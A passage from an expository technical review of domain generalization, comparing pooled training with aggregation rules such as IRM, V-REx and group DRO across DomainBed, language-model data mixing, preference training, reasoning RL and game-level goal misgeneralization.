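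Zaveri designed the rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, then fixed it before testing it on TerraIncognita and on SVIRO, a set of images taken inside ten car models. With the two datasets weighted equally, the rule's advantage over merged validation was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It did better on five target domains and worse on nine, with effects ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car. The rule's settings had a better leave-one-domain-out score than merged validation's in all 14 cases, including the nine where they did worse on the target.

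On the two design datasets, Zaveri measured the target accuracy of all 64 combinations. The combinations picked by merged validation were on average 0.9 points below the best, compared with 2.1 points for those picked by the plain leave-one-domain-out average. The leave-one-domain-out average ranked the 64 combinations better than merged validation did on OfficeHome, but worse on VLCS.

This is a small single-author study with one pretrained network and short training runs. All the models used pooled training, so it doesn't test how to choose a penalty strength. It does suggest that leaving out domains isn't necessarily worth the extra computation.

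### A tuning protocol

The following procedure suits a comparison between an aggregation rule and pooled training when no target labels are available.

1. Set aside at least one whole domain for the final test. If possible, include a domain where a suspected shortcut behaves differently.
2. Write down the range of settings, the number of trials and the selection procedure before training. Give pooled training the same number of trials, and tune its learning rate, training length, data augmentation and weight averaging.
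3. Split each remaining domain into training and validation parts. During every run, record the risk on each part of each domain at regular intervals, and plot these as separate curves.
4. Choose settings for both methods by the fixed procedure. With many training domains, compare the choices from merged validation and from leaving out domains. With two or three, leaving out domains may remove the variation that the rule needs.
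5. Retrain both methods from scratch with the chosen settings and several random seeds.
6. Evaluate once on the domains set aside, and report the difference between the methods for each domain as well as the average.

A new method should be compared with pooled training run in the same code, rather than with results published in other papers. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) does this by comparing its method with unmodified DomainBed training, and it chooses the stopping point without using target data.

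The curves in step 3 help to find out why a penalty works or fails:

| Pattern in the risk curves | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The worst domain's validation risk falls and the others barely change | The rule is correcting a real weakness | Keep the setting and test it with more seeds |
| The gap closes mainly because the easiest domain's risk rises | The model is giving up a shortcut, or the other domains have noisier labels | Change the shortcut directly in some inputs, or relabel a sample |
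| Training risks are near zero everywhere but validation risks still differ | The network has memorized its training data | Start the penalty earlier, stop sooner or regularize more |
| Every risk jumps to the level of a constant guess when the penalty starts | The penalty is too strong or starts too early | Weaken it or extend the warm-up, the initial period with little or no penalty |

Choosing the penalty by accuracy on merged validation data will usually select the weakest one. One alternative is to set a limit in advance on how much accuracy to give up on the training domains, then use the strongest penalty within that limit. On Colored MNIST, the limit must be at least 10 points, the difference between 85% and 75%. Few people would accept such a loss without a separate reason to distrust colour, so this procedure still requires an assumption about which features are unreliable, though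 it makes that assumption explicit.

The number of seeds matters because most reported gains are small. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.25 points, the difference between two methods' mean scores over five independent runs each has a standard error of 1.4 points. Reducing that to 0.5 takes about 40 runs per method. Zaveri also compared settings under matching seeds. In 11 of 14 cases on the two test datasets, the proposed rule's choice did better than the standard one on some seeds and worse on others.

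### What DomainBed found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. Its first version covers seven image datasets and nine methods, including pooled training, group DRO and IRM. They treated each domain in turn as the target. For each method and target, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, and repeated the entire study three times with new random choices. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

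In DomainBed, pooled training averaged 67.0% accuracy when settings were chosen on the training domains. The other methods ranged from 65.5% for group DRO to 67.2% for CORAL. No method beat pooled training's average by more than one point under any of the three selection procedures. Pooled training also beat the best published results cited in the DomainBed paper on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%).

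They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and say that rival methods might gain from the same improvements. REx did gain, from 71.1% on PACS in an older published result to the 85.8% that Krueger and colleagues later reported for V-REx under DomainBed's protocol. Comparing the older figure with DomainBed's pooled result would have made REx appear to lower accuracy by more than 14 points.

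The comparison under equal conditions, with settings chosen on the training domains, is much closer:

| Dataset | Pooled training | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |

The standard error on PACS is 0.5 points for pooled training and 1.1 for IRM, so these results give no reason to prefer any of the three methods.

The Colored MNIST figures look very different from the well-known ones, in which V-REx reached 68.7% and pooled training 17.1%. Those figures describe only the target where colour is usually wrong, and the researchers had tuned the settings on the test set. DomainBed instead averages over all three possible targets. For pooled training, the results were as follows:

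| Target domain (how often colour is wrong) | Training domains | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% and 90% | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| 20% | 10% and 90% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| 90% | 10% and 20% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | | 52.0% | 58.5% |

The first two targets are easy for pooled training because the training data include the domain with reversed colours. Merging domains where colour is wrong 20% and 90% of the time makes it wrong 55% of the time overall, so colour is nearly useless and the network learns the digit instead. Only the third target tests whether a method can reject a shortcut that helps in both training domains. All nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on this target when their settings were chosen using the training domains, but IRM reached 65.2% when its settings were chosen using the target.

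IRM can therefore find a good solution, but validation on the training domains does not select it. Comparing IRM tuned on the target (an average of 70.2%) with pooled training tuned on the training domains (52.0%) would show a gain of 18 points, but 6.5 of those points would disappear if pooled training were also tuned on the target.

Leave-one-domain-out validation lowered pooled training's average accuracy on Colored MNIST from 52.0% to 34.2%. To see why, suppose the target is the domain where colour is wrong 10% of the time, so the training domains have colour errors of 20% and 90%. A model trained only on the first follows the colour and is right 10% of the time on the second. A model trained only on the second reverses the colour and is right 20% of the time on the first. Their average of 15% is far worse than guessing, so the procedure tends to select settings under which the network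 learns almost nothing. The final accuracies on the two easy targets, 46.0% and 46.6%, fit this explanation.

Colored MNIST also has a large effect on comparisons of the overall average. The next table separates it from the other six datasets.

| Settings chosen on | Pooled, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Pooled, other six | IRM, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
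| Left-out training domains | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Target domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

When the settings are chosen using target data, IRM's overall average is slightly higher than pooled training's (69.2% against 68.9%), but that lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST.

Similar averages over targets can hide differences on individual targets. Group DRO and pooled training averaged 47.0% and 47.2% on TerraIncognita, but group DRO was 5.4 points ahead at camera location 46 and 3.6 points behind at location 100. With three repetitions, it is hard to know how much of these differences is noise.

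*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and seeds didn't reproduce its published results, because they generated different combinations of settings. This is reason to distrust small differences, but it doesn't undermine the broad finding, which later studies have mostly confirmed.

### Later benchmarks and better pooled training

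DomainBed's original numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because pooled training has improved and researchers have tested many more methods. Early results on WILDS, which appeared in 2021, were similar to DomainBed's. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies suggesting that no method consistently beats pooled training on either benchmark. Some methods do beat it on particular datasets, as Fish did on four of the six WILDS datasets that Shi and colleagues used.

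Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022) reached a more positive conclusion in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on artificial and real shifts, and found improvements over plain pooled training. The large gains came mostly from pretraining and data augmentation, not from rules that use domain labels, and the best method varied by dataset and shift.

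*OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2025) trains a model to predict the best method from the dataset and reports that the model learns non-trivial decision rules. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) splits a method's error into several components, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show why the method failed.

*ERM++* (2023) improves pooled training without changing its objective. It tunes the length of training, the starting weights and the regularization, which earlier comparisons had largely left alone. With a vision transformer, it outperformed ordinary pooled training by 15%, far more than any aggregation rule had gained in DomainBed's comparison. Methods such as SWAD remain useful because they can build on ERM++, but a rule that beats the 2020 baseline may still lose to pooled training with current practice.

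*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a possible reason for the contrast between Colored MNIST and most of DomainBed. It argues that a shortcut is easier to remove when it involves few features and changes strongly between domains, as colour does in Colored MNIST. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs and drawings tend to be subtler and involve many features at once.

Its experiments also show that IRM's advantage can shrink with more data. The table gives target accuracy on a variant of Colored MNIST, averaged over five seeds.

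| Training examples | Pooled training | IRM | Network given only grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

Pooled training does far better here than on the standard version, so colour must be much less of an obstacle. Collecting 1,500 more examples raised pooled training's accuracy by 21 points, while switching to IRM raised accuracy by at most 3 points. More data wouldn't have the same effect on the standard version, because colour is the better predictor in both training domains regardless of the number of examples.

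### What large-scale pretraining changes

Most of these experiments start from a network pretrained on a large collection of images. If that collection includes sketches, a target domain of sketches isn't really unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) describes this as a leak of test information through the pretrained weights. Training from scratch would avoid the leak, but datasets such as PACS and VLCS are too small for that. The paper recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which are trained without human labels, and testing each method on several target domains.

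Models trained on billions of web images make the problem worse. CLIP, for example, does well on many supposedly new visual styles. This could be because large-scale training helps a network generalize between styles, or because the network has already seen most of them.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separates the two explanations by controlling which styles the training data contain. It draws two subsets from LAION, a very large web collection: one of natural images and one of renditions, such as drawings. It trains CLIP models on each subset and on mixtures of different proportions and sizes. Models trained on only one subset drop to roughly the level of networks trained on ImageNet, a much smaller and older collection. CLIP's robustness to new styles therefore depends heavily on having seen similar styles.

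Pretraining is therefore more a way of adding domains than an alternative to choosing them. It is often the easiest improvement when the web contains many examples of the target. It offers less assurance for a new hospital scanner, whose images are probably rare or absent in public data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen, who has studied these benchmarks at Stanford and MIT, disputes the common assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. He says that some critical situations need models that are more robust to spurious correlations.

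Pretraining also makes good results harder to interpret. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran vision-language models on their test collections without further training, the models that did better on data from the training domains also did better on the examples that were hardest for ordinary classifiers. The researchers don't count this as evidence of robustness, because neither set of examples was in the models' designated training data. Most of the collections are also public, so both sets might have been in the pretraining data.

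### Whether the benchmarks can detect an advantage

Pooled training may also have done well because the benchmarks contain few shifts where relying on a shortcut hurts. In Colored MNIST, for example, the digit rule is wrong 25% of the time, so removing colour improves accuracy only if colour is wrong more often than that in the target.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, turn this idea into a test for benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably measure a model's dependence on spurious correlations. Under these conditions, accuracy on the training distribution shouldn't have a strong positive correlation with accuracy on the target across models. Yet most leading benchmarks show this correlation, known as "accuracy on the line". The researchers conclude that these benchmarks are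 misspecified, meaning that they don't measure what their users want to measure.

The choice of domains within a benchmark can likewise make pooled training look fragile or robust. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, accuracy in the worst domain remained far below the typical accuracy. When the new domain had mostly reversed colours, like the hard target, the gap was much smaller.

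Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution can also have higher accuracy on the target overall, yet do worse on part of it. Suppose model A has 80% accuracy on the training distribution and model B has 90%. On 70% of the target examples, A has 70% accuracy and B has 85%. On the other 30%, A has 60% and B has 45%. B's average accuracy on the target is still higher, at 73% compared with 67% for A.

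Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such hidden groups in existing benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models with different architectures, starting weights and settings, and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for the subset $s$ of a given size $S$ on which the trend is most negative:

$$\min_s\;\mathrm{corr}\big(a_{\text{train}},\,a_{\text{target}}(s)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |s|=S$$

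Here $a_{\text{train}}$ lists the models' accuracies on held-out data from the training domains, and $a_{\text{target}}(s)$ lists their accuracies on the subset, both on a transformed scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The researchers check each subset with models that were not used to choose it. The table gives the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target examples | Size of subset | Share of target |
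|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target and −0.60 on the selected 77%, so the upward trend must come from the other 23% of the images. On TerraIncognita, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000 images. Many of the selected images had hidden animals or came from infrared cameras, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data.

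OODSelect searches for negative trends, but checks suggest that it would not find them in just any dataset. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. PACS has only a small subset with a negative trend, even though the search was equally unconstrained there. When the models used for selection and for checking came from different architecture families, the negative trend on the X-rays weakened but didn't disappear.

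The cause of the trends is less certain. Wrong labels could produce a negative trend, because an accurate model disagrees with a wrong label more often than an inaccurate one does. That might matter for the small subset in PACS, but it can't plausibly account for 77% of the X-rays. A different labelling convention at the target hospital could also explain the X-ray trend. Certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common among patients in the selected X-rays than in the rest, but the researchers didn't identify a specific shortcut. In an early abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging, but in the published one they wrote only that it "can be".

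In this study, better ordinary training worsens performance on a large group of X-rays, which is a reason to look for another method. The results don't show that IRM or REx would do better on the selected X-rays, because the models differ in architecture, starting weights and settings.

The criticism of the benchmarks is convincing for datasets such as PACS, whose domains differ mainly in style. Good results for pooled training on these datasets are weak evidence of how it would perform when a shortcut that works in training fails on the target data.

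Colored MNIST does contain the right kind of shift, yet none of the aggregation rules in DomainBed solved its hard target without target labels, so the criticism doesn't excuse their failure. A benchmark that satisfies the conditions of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues would make this selection problem more common, because accuracy on the training domains isn't a reliable way to choose between models if it doesn't rise with accuracy on the target. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that, where the two accuracies conflict, existing studies that select models by accuracy on the training distribution necessarily miss the best ones.

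A fair test of these rules therefore needs both a shift that lowers the accuracy of models relying on the shortcut and some legitimate information for choosing the settings. A separate validation domain can supply that information even if it doesn't closely resemble the target. On Colored MNIST, a validation domain where colour is wrong 30% of the time would be enough, because the digit rule would score 75% and the colour rule 70%. With 1,000 labelled examples from that domain, the 5-point difference would be about two and a half standard errors.

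## Language models and reinforcement learning

Most of the tests so far used images or tables grouped by where they came from. In language-model training, a domain can also be a source of text, a group of people who judge answers, or a set of problems of similar difficulty. In reinforcement learning, it can be a level of a game. The same aggregation rules apply, but much of this work tests models only on the kinds of data used in training. A better score on the hardest training group is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform on a domain not seen in training.

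### Choosing the text mixture for pretraining

Language models are trained on a mixture of sources such as web pages, books and computer code, and developers must decide how much of each to include. Group DRO would favour the source with the highest loss per token (a word or piece of a word), even if that text is simply hard to predict and the model has little left to learn from it.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use the excess loss instead, meaning the gap between a model's loss and that of a reference model. This resembles minimax regret, except that a single reference model replaces the best possible model for each domain. The method has three steps:

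1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on the excess losses, and record the domain weights at every step.
3. Average those weights over the whole run, and use them as sampling proportions for ordinary training of a large model.

With $L_i$ for the average loss per token on source $i$, the proxy's objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_\alpha\sum_i\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\text{ref})\big],$$

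where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. DoReMi therefore uses worst-case training only to choose the data. It discards the proxy, and the final model comes from plain pooled training on the new mixture.

Group DRO's optimizer requires non-negative losses, so the algorithm sets the excess loss to zero on every token where the proxy's loss is lower than the reference model's, and then averages. If the proxy's loss is 1 higher on half the tokens and 1 lower on the other half, the average excess loss is zero without this clipping and 0.5 with it. The weights may therefore partly reflect how much the two models' per-token losses differ on a source.

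The main experiment used The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. Two models with 280 million parameters determined the sampling weight of each source for training a model with 8 billion parameters, using 8% of the large model's training compute. The share of general web pages from Pile-CC rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 10.7% to 0.5%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with The Pile's default mixture. It took 75,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that the default mixture produced after 200,000.

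Its loss also fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share of the training data had shrunk. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training more on the sources in between also lowers the loss on the others.

The proxies themselves did less well. The table compares models with 1 billion parameters, using log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token.

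| Training | Average over sources | Worst source | Sources better than default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 1.87 | 1.94 | |
| Proxy, trained with group DRO | 2.02 | 2.11 | 0 of 22 |
| Ordinary training with the proxy's weights | 1.83 | 1.92 | 19 of 22 |

The group DRO model was worse than pooled training on every source, but the source weights it learned produced a better model. The researchers suspect that multiplying the losses by the weights works less well than sampling the data in those proportions. The smaller 280-million-parameter proxy, however, beat the default mixture on 19 sources.

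The weights also depend on the size of the proxy. The larger proxy put more weight on a different collection of web pages, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained with its weights had an average loss of 1.54, compared with 1.40 for the smaller proxy's weights and 1.64 for the default. DoReMi can therefore find a good mixture, but there is no reason to think it finds the best one. On another dataset, GLaM, one round of DoReMi did no better than equal proportions. A second round, with a reference model trained with the weights from the first, did as well as weights that earlier researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

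Fitted mixing laws are the main alternative. *Data Mixing Laws* (2024) trains small models on several mixtures and fits a formula for the loss on each source:

$$L_i(r)=c_i+k_i\exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}r_j\Big)$$

Here $r_j$ is the share of source $j$, and $t_{ij}$ measures how much text from source $j$ helps or hurts prediction on source $i$. Once fitted, the formula can be used for any goal, such as a low average loss or a low loss on one important source. *RegMix* (2024) similarly fits a regression to results from many tiny models, and reports matching or beating DoReMi with about a tenth of the compute.

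*Aioli* (2024) gives reason to doubt both approaches. It compared several mixing methods, including DoReMi and fitted laws, and found that none consistently beat sampling every source equally. It attributed this to inaccurate estimates of how the loss depends on the mixture.

The Pile's validation text comes from the same 22 sources as its training text, so lower loss on it isn't evidence of robustness to an unseen source. The five tasks are new to the model, but at least one, TriviaQA, draws on Wikipedia, which is in the mixture. A direct test would be to choose the mixture weights and train the model without one source, such as legal opinions, then measure the loss on that source.

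### Preferences that differ between people

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Pooling these judgements favours the majority. Suppose 80% of the judgements come from people who always prefer answer A and 20% from people who always prefer B. With log loss, pooled training leads the model to predict that A is better with probability 0.8, so the loss is 0.22 for the majority group and 1.61 for the minority. Group DRO lowers that probability to 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. The losses are now equal, but the model's predictions no longer reflect either group's preference.

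Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, add group DRO's changing weights to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer $y^+$ relative to the rejected answer $y^-$ by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

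where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The method averages this loss within each group and raises the weight of the groups where it is highest.

Their prompts also include the group's identity, so the model can learn different answers for different groups and avoid the forced compromise in the example. On survey questions answered by people in several countries, the method improved results for the worst-off group. This protects groups already in the training data, but people from a country with no training data might agree with any of those groups or with none.

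Training data often has no group labels. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Rui Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that infers the groups during reinforcement learning. The method sorts the data into groups so that the model's performance differs as much as possible between them, then trains one policy (the model's way of choosing answers) to do well on the harder groups. It also lets the policy move further from its starting point on hard data than on easy data, where the model might otherwise over-optimize the reward. The researchers report more stable training and better generalization.

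Without further assumptions, though, the split with the largest difference in performance just separates high rewards from low ones. A reward may be low because a shortcut failed, because the request is difficult, or because the reward model misjudged a good answer. Giving the low-reward group more weight helps in only some of these cases. This ambiguity also limits EIIL and XRM.

Researchers can also apply an invariance penalty to the reward model, the network that predicts human judgements and supplies the training reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalizes differences in the reward model's internal representations between answers that differ in an attribute such as length. The paper reports less reliance on several spurious attributes.

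However, such attributes can be legitimately related to quality. If long answers are more often good than short ones, giving long and short answers the same distribution of features makes some errors unavoidable, as it does for hospitals with different disease rates. Matching the distributions separately within good answers and within bad answers avoids this conflict. Equalizing risks instead of features looks less promising for language models, because the V-REx penalty halved the rate of consistent safety answers in the experiment with Qwen-2.5-14B.

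### Reasoning problems grouped by difficulty

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems needs no human judgements, because a program can check the answers. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) define domains by how often the model currently succeeds. They keep a running estimate of each problem's pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight answers is correct. They sort the problems into ten bins by this estimate, so a problem changes bins as the model improves.

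Their method, Prompt-GDRO, adds an adversary to GRPO. The adversary keeps a smoothed average $S_b$ of the training loss in each bin and multiplies the scores of all answers in bin $b$ by

$$\omega_b=\exp(\eta S_b),$$

with limits on both $S_b$ and $\omega_b$. The experiments use $\eta=0.65$ and cap $\omega_b$ at 15. A higher multiplier makes problems in that bin change the model more, while the number of sampled answers stays the same.

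Most of the weight went to bins with a pass@8 of 60% to 90%, although the name suggests that the hardest problems get the most. If attempts are independent, that range corresponds to a single-attempt success rate of only 11% to 25%, compared with less than 1.3% in the lowest bin, where pass@8 is below 10%.

More weight on that lowest bin would help little. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a problem from the reward of each answer, so if all four sampled answers are wrong, all four scores are zero and stay zero when multiplied by 15. At a success rate of 1.3%, at least 94% of problems would produce four wrong answers. At rates of 11% to 25%, between 37% and 68% of problems produce a mixture of right and wrong answers that the model can learn from.

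The same subtraction makes the adversary's loss a poor measure of difficulty. If three of four answers to a problem are right, their scores are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. If only one is right, the signs reverse. The scores add up to zero in both cases, so the loss starts near zero for both easy and hard problems. Differences appear only as the policy moves away from the version that produced the answers. The experiments also divide each bin's loss by the bin's share of the batch, which amplifies the signal from rare bins. The procedure is therefore better described as adaptive weighting than as training for the worst group.

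Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table compares Prompt-GDRO with ordinary GRPO. GPQA is a test of difficult science questions, and its columns give accuracy averaged over eight answers.

| Model | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8, Prompt-GDRO | GPQA, GRPO | GPQA, Prompt-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 26.4% | 29.3% |
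| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 35.5% | 40.9% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 42.3% | 43.8% |

The average relative gain in pass@8 is 10.6%, or about 6 percentage points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and have no error bars, so chance may have inflated some of the differences.

GPQA is the only test outside mathematics. The gains there, from 1.6 to 5.3 points, are mildly encouraging, but the paper lists GPQA among its mathematical benchmarks and doesn't present it as a test on a new domain. The researchers write that they did not systematically evaluate distribution shift and that generalization to new distributions wasn't a primary motivation. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 39.6%, but this is also a gain on known groups.

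A variant called Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model samples for each problem instead of changing the weights, and keeps the average at four. According to its theory, this number should be proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$, where $v_b$ measures how noisy the gradient is in bin $b$. For two equally common bins with $v_b=1$ and $v_b=9$, the first gets two answers per problem and the second gets six. The average noise, $v_b/n_b$ with $n_b$ answers per problem, is then 1, compared with 1.25 when both bins get four.

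Rollout-GDRO raised pass@8 by 10.1% on average, almost as much as Prompt-GDRO. Much of the benefit of grouping by difficulty may therefore come from a clearer learning signal on problems the model can sometimes solve, which wouldn't necessarily make the model robust to new kinds of problems.

### The same logic in different subjects

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, construct domains that share the relation they want the model to learn. They had GPT-4.5 extract the logical structure of 50,000 reasoning problems and write four versions of each, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. After filtering, 39,000 sets of four remained. They then trained a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, on GPT-4.5's worked solutions.

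Invariant gradient alignment (IGA) is a softer version of the AND-mask. For each component $j$ of the gradient, it computes the average $\bar g_j$ and the variance $V_j$ over the four subjects, then uses

$$g_j^{\text{IGA}}=\bar g_j\,e^{-\tau V_j},\qquad \tau=0.5.$$

The mask should shrink components on which the subjects disagree and leave the rest unchanged. Training updates only small low-rank matrices added to the network, so the method applies the mask to the full weight matrix and then compresses the result back into low-rank form.

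The table shows average accuracy over the shifted tests from three benchmarks of scientific, logical and reading-based reasoning. Pareto-GS searches for a compromise between the subjects' gradients.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled training | 65.5% |
| IRM | 68.7% |
| V-REx | 69.3% |
| SAND-mask | 70.8% |
| Pareto-GS | 73.0% |
| IGA with randomly grouped problems | 73.0% |
| Matched problems, gradients averaged without a mask | 74.6% |
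| IGA | 78.8% |

The paper's pooled baseline is probably too weak to show how much the aggregation rules help, though the results would otherwise be some of the strongest evidence for such a rule in language models. Averaging the gradients of matched problems without a mask is pooled training with equal weight on each subject. Yet it scored 9.1 points above the pooled baseline, which the researchers say used the same data without the grouping, and it also beat every rival rule. The baseline may still be sound if some undescribed difference explains that gap.

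The mask's effect is also puzzlingly small. For the two gradients used earlier to illustrate the AND-mask, $(0.5,-0.2)$ and $(0.3,0.4)$, the IGA mask multiplies the conflicting component by 0.956, whereas the AND-mask would remove it. Real components are far smaller than these. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a gradient of total length 1 has components of about 0.00024, and the mask would then differ from 1 by only a few parts in a hundred million. The gradients would need rescaling for $\tau=0.5$ to matter, but the published algorithm doesn't rescale them.

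The tests also involve less distribution shift than they appear to. For ARB, one of the three benchmarks, the researchers held back law and biology questions, but the generated training problems include legal reasoning and biological inference. ReClor's test questions are harder but don't come from a new subject. LogiQA 2.0 has a clearer shift, from business and academic texts to news and government reports. On that benchmark, IGA scored 74.8%, compared with 70.4% for plain averaging of matched problems.

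Anyone who generates domains by rewriting examples needs to keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. In the paper, when versions of the same problem could fall on both sides, accuracy rose by about 10 points, and the student model outscored GPT-4.5 on ARB.

### Game levels and the wrong goal

Adding a few CoinRun levels where the coin isn't at the end may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. An agent that always runs to the end earns 0.99 on average, and one that seeks the coin earns 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce either agent.

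Regret, here the best achievable reward on a level minus the reward earned, distinguishes the two agents. The coin-seeking agent has no regret on any level, while the agent that runs to the end has a regret of 1 on each of the rare levels. Minimizing the worst-case regret therefore rules out running to the end, however rare those levels are. Maximizing the worst-case reward would work less well, because a level with an unreachable coin gives every agent a reward of 0 and would dominate training. Every agent's regret on that level is also 0, so it doesn't affect the worst-case regret.

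Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) develop this argument in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They prove that a policy close to optimal in worst-case regret cannot pursue the wrong goal, whereas a policy close to optimal only on average can. This result requires that some possible levels make the intended and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

In experiments with agents in simple grid worlds, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization. Methods that search for levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often were more robust, though they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

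This is more direct evidence about goals than the earlier CoinRun experiment with the AND-mask, because the test levels distinguish the intended goal from the substitute. The method mainly protects against rare levels becoming common.

### One agent for many simulators

A broader training set may make a special aggregation rule unnecessary. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on about 710 million steps from 209 tasks in ten simulator suites, covering robot control, driving, heating systems and other problems. The agent learns by imitating expert actions in the pooled data. It adapts to a new task by reading a record of recent observations, actions and rewards, without changing its weights.

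The researchers held out 46 tasks. Given expert demonstrations of a held-out task as input, the agent reached 102% of the expert's score in driving, 100% in a set of control problems, 92% in heating and cooling, and 78% in managing buildings' energy use. Random actions score 0% on this scale.

All the held-out tasks come from the ten training suites, and some differ only slightly from training tasks. The additional tests on MuJoCo, a suite of simulated robots, change gravity by 10% or thicken the surrounding fluid. In an industrial control suite, a setting ranges from 0 to 75 in training and from 80 to 100 in the test tasks. Without demonstrations, the agent matched the expert on all five of these industrial tasks, so ordinary pooled training can produce an agent that extrapolates modestly beyond the training range of a setting.

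Tasks that required a new skill were much harder. Without demonstrations, the agent scored 0%, 0%, 10%, 20% and 60% on five unseen manipulation tasks in the Meta-World suite. On two of four unseen tasks using a pair of robotic hands, it did worse than random actions.

These results don't show whether training on ten suites is better than training on one. The main experiments compare Vintix II with two earlier general-purpose agents, not with copies of the same agent trained on single suites. Vintix II beat the original Vintix by 63 percentage points on the unseen Meta-World tasks, but it also had a different training objective and more than three times as much data. A fair comparison would keep the network and the amount of data from the tested suite fixed, and vary only whether the other nine suites were included.

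Even a clear advantage in that comparison would apply only to new tasks in familiar simulators. Vintix II has separate input and output layers for each format of observations and actions, so it cannot operate a simulator with a new format. One of the held-out tasks with robotic hands had such a format, and the researchers scored the agent zero on it.
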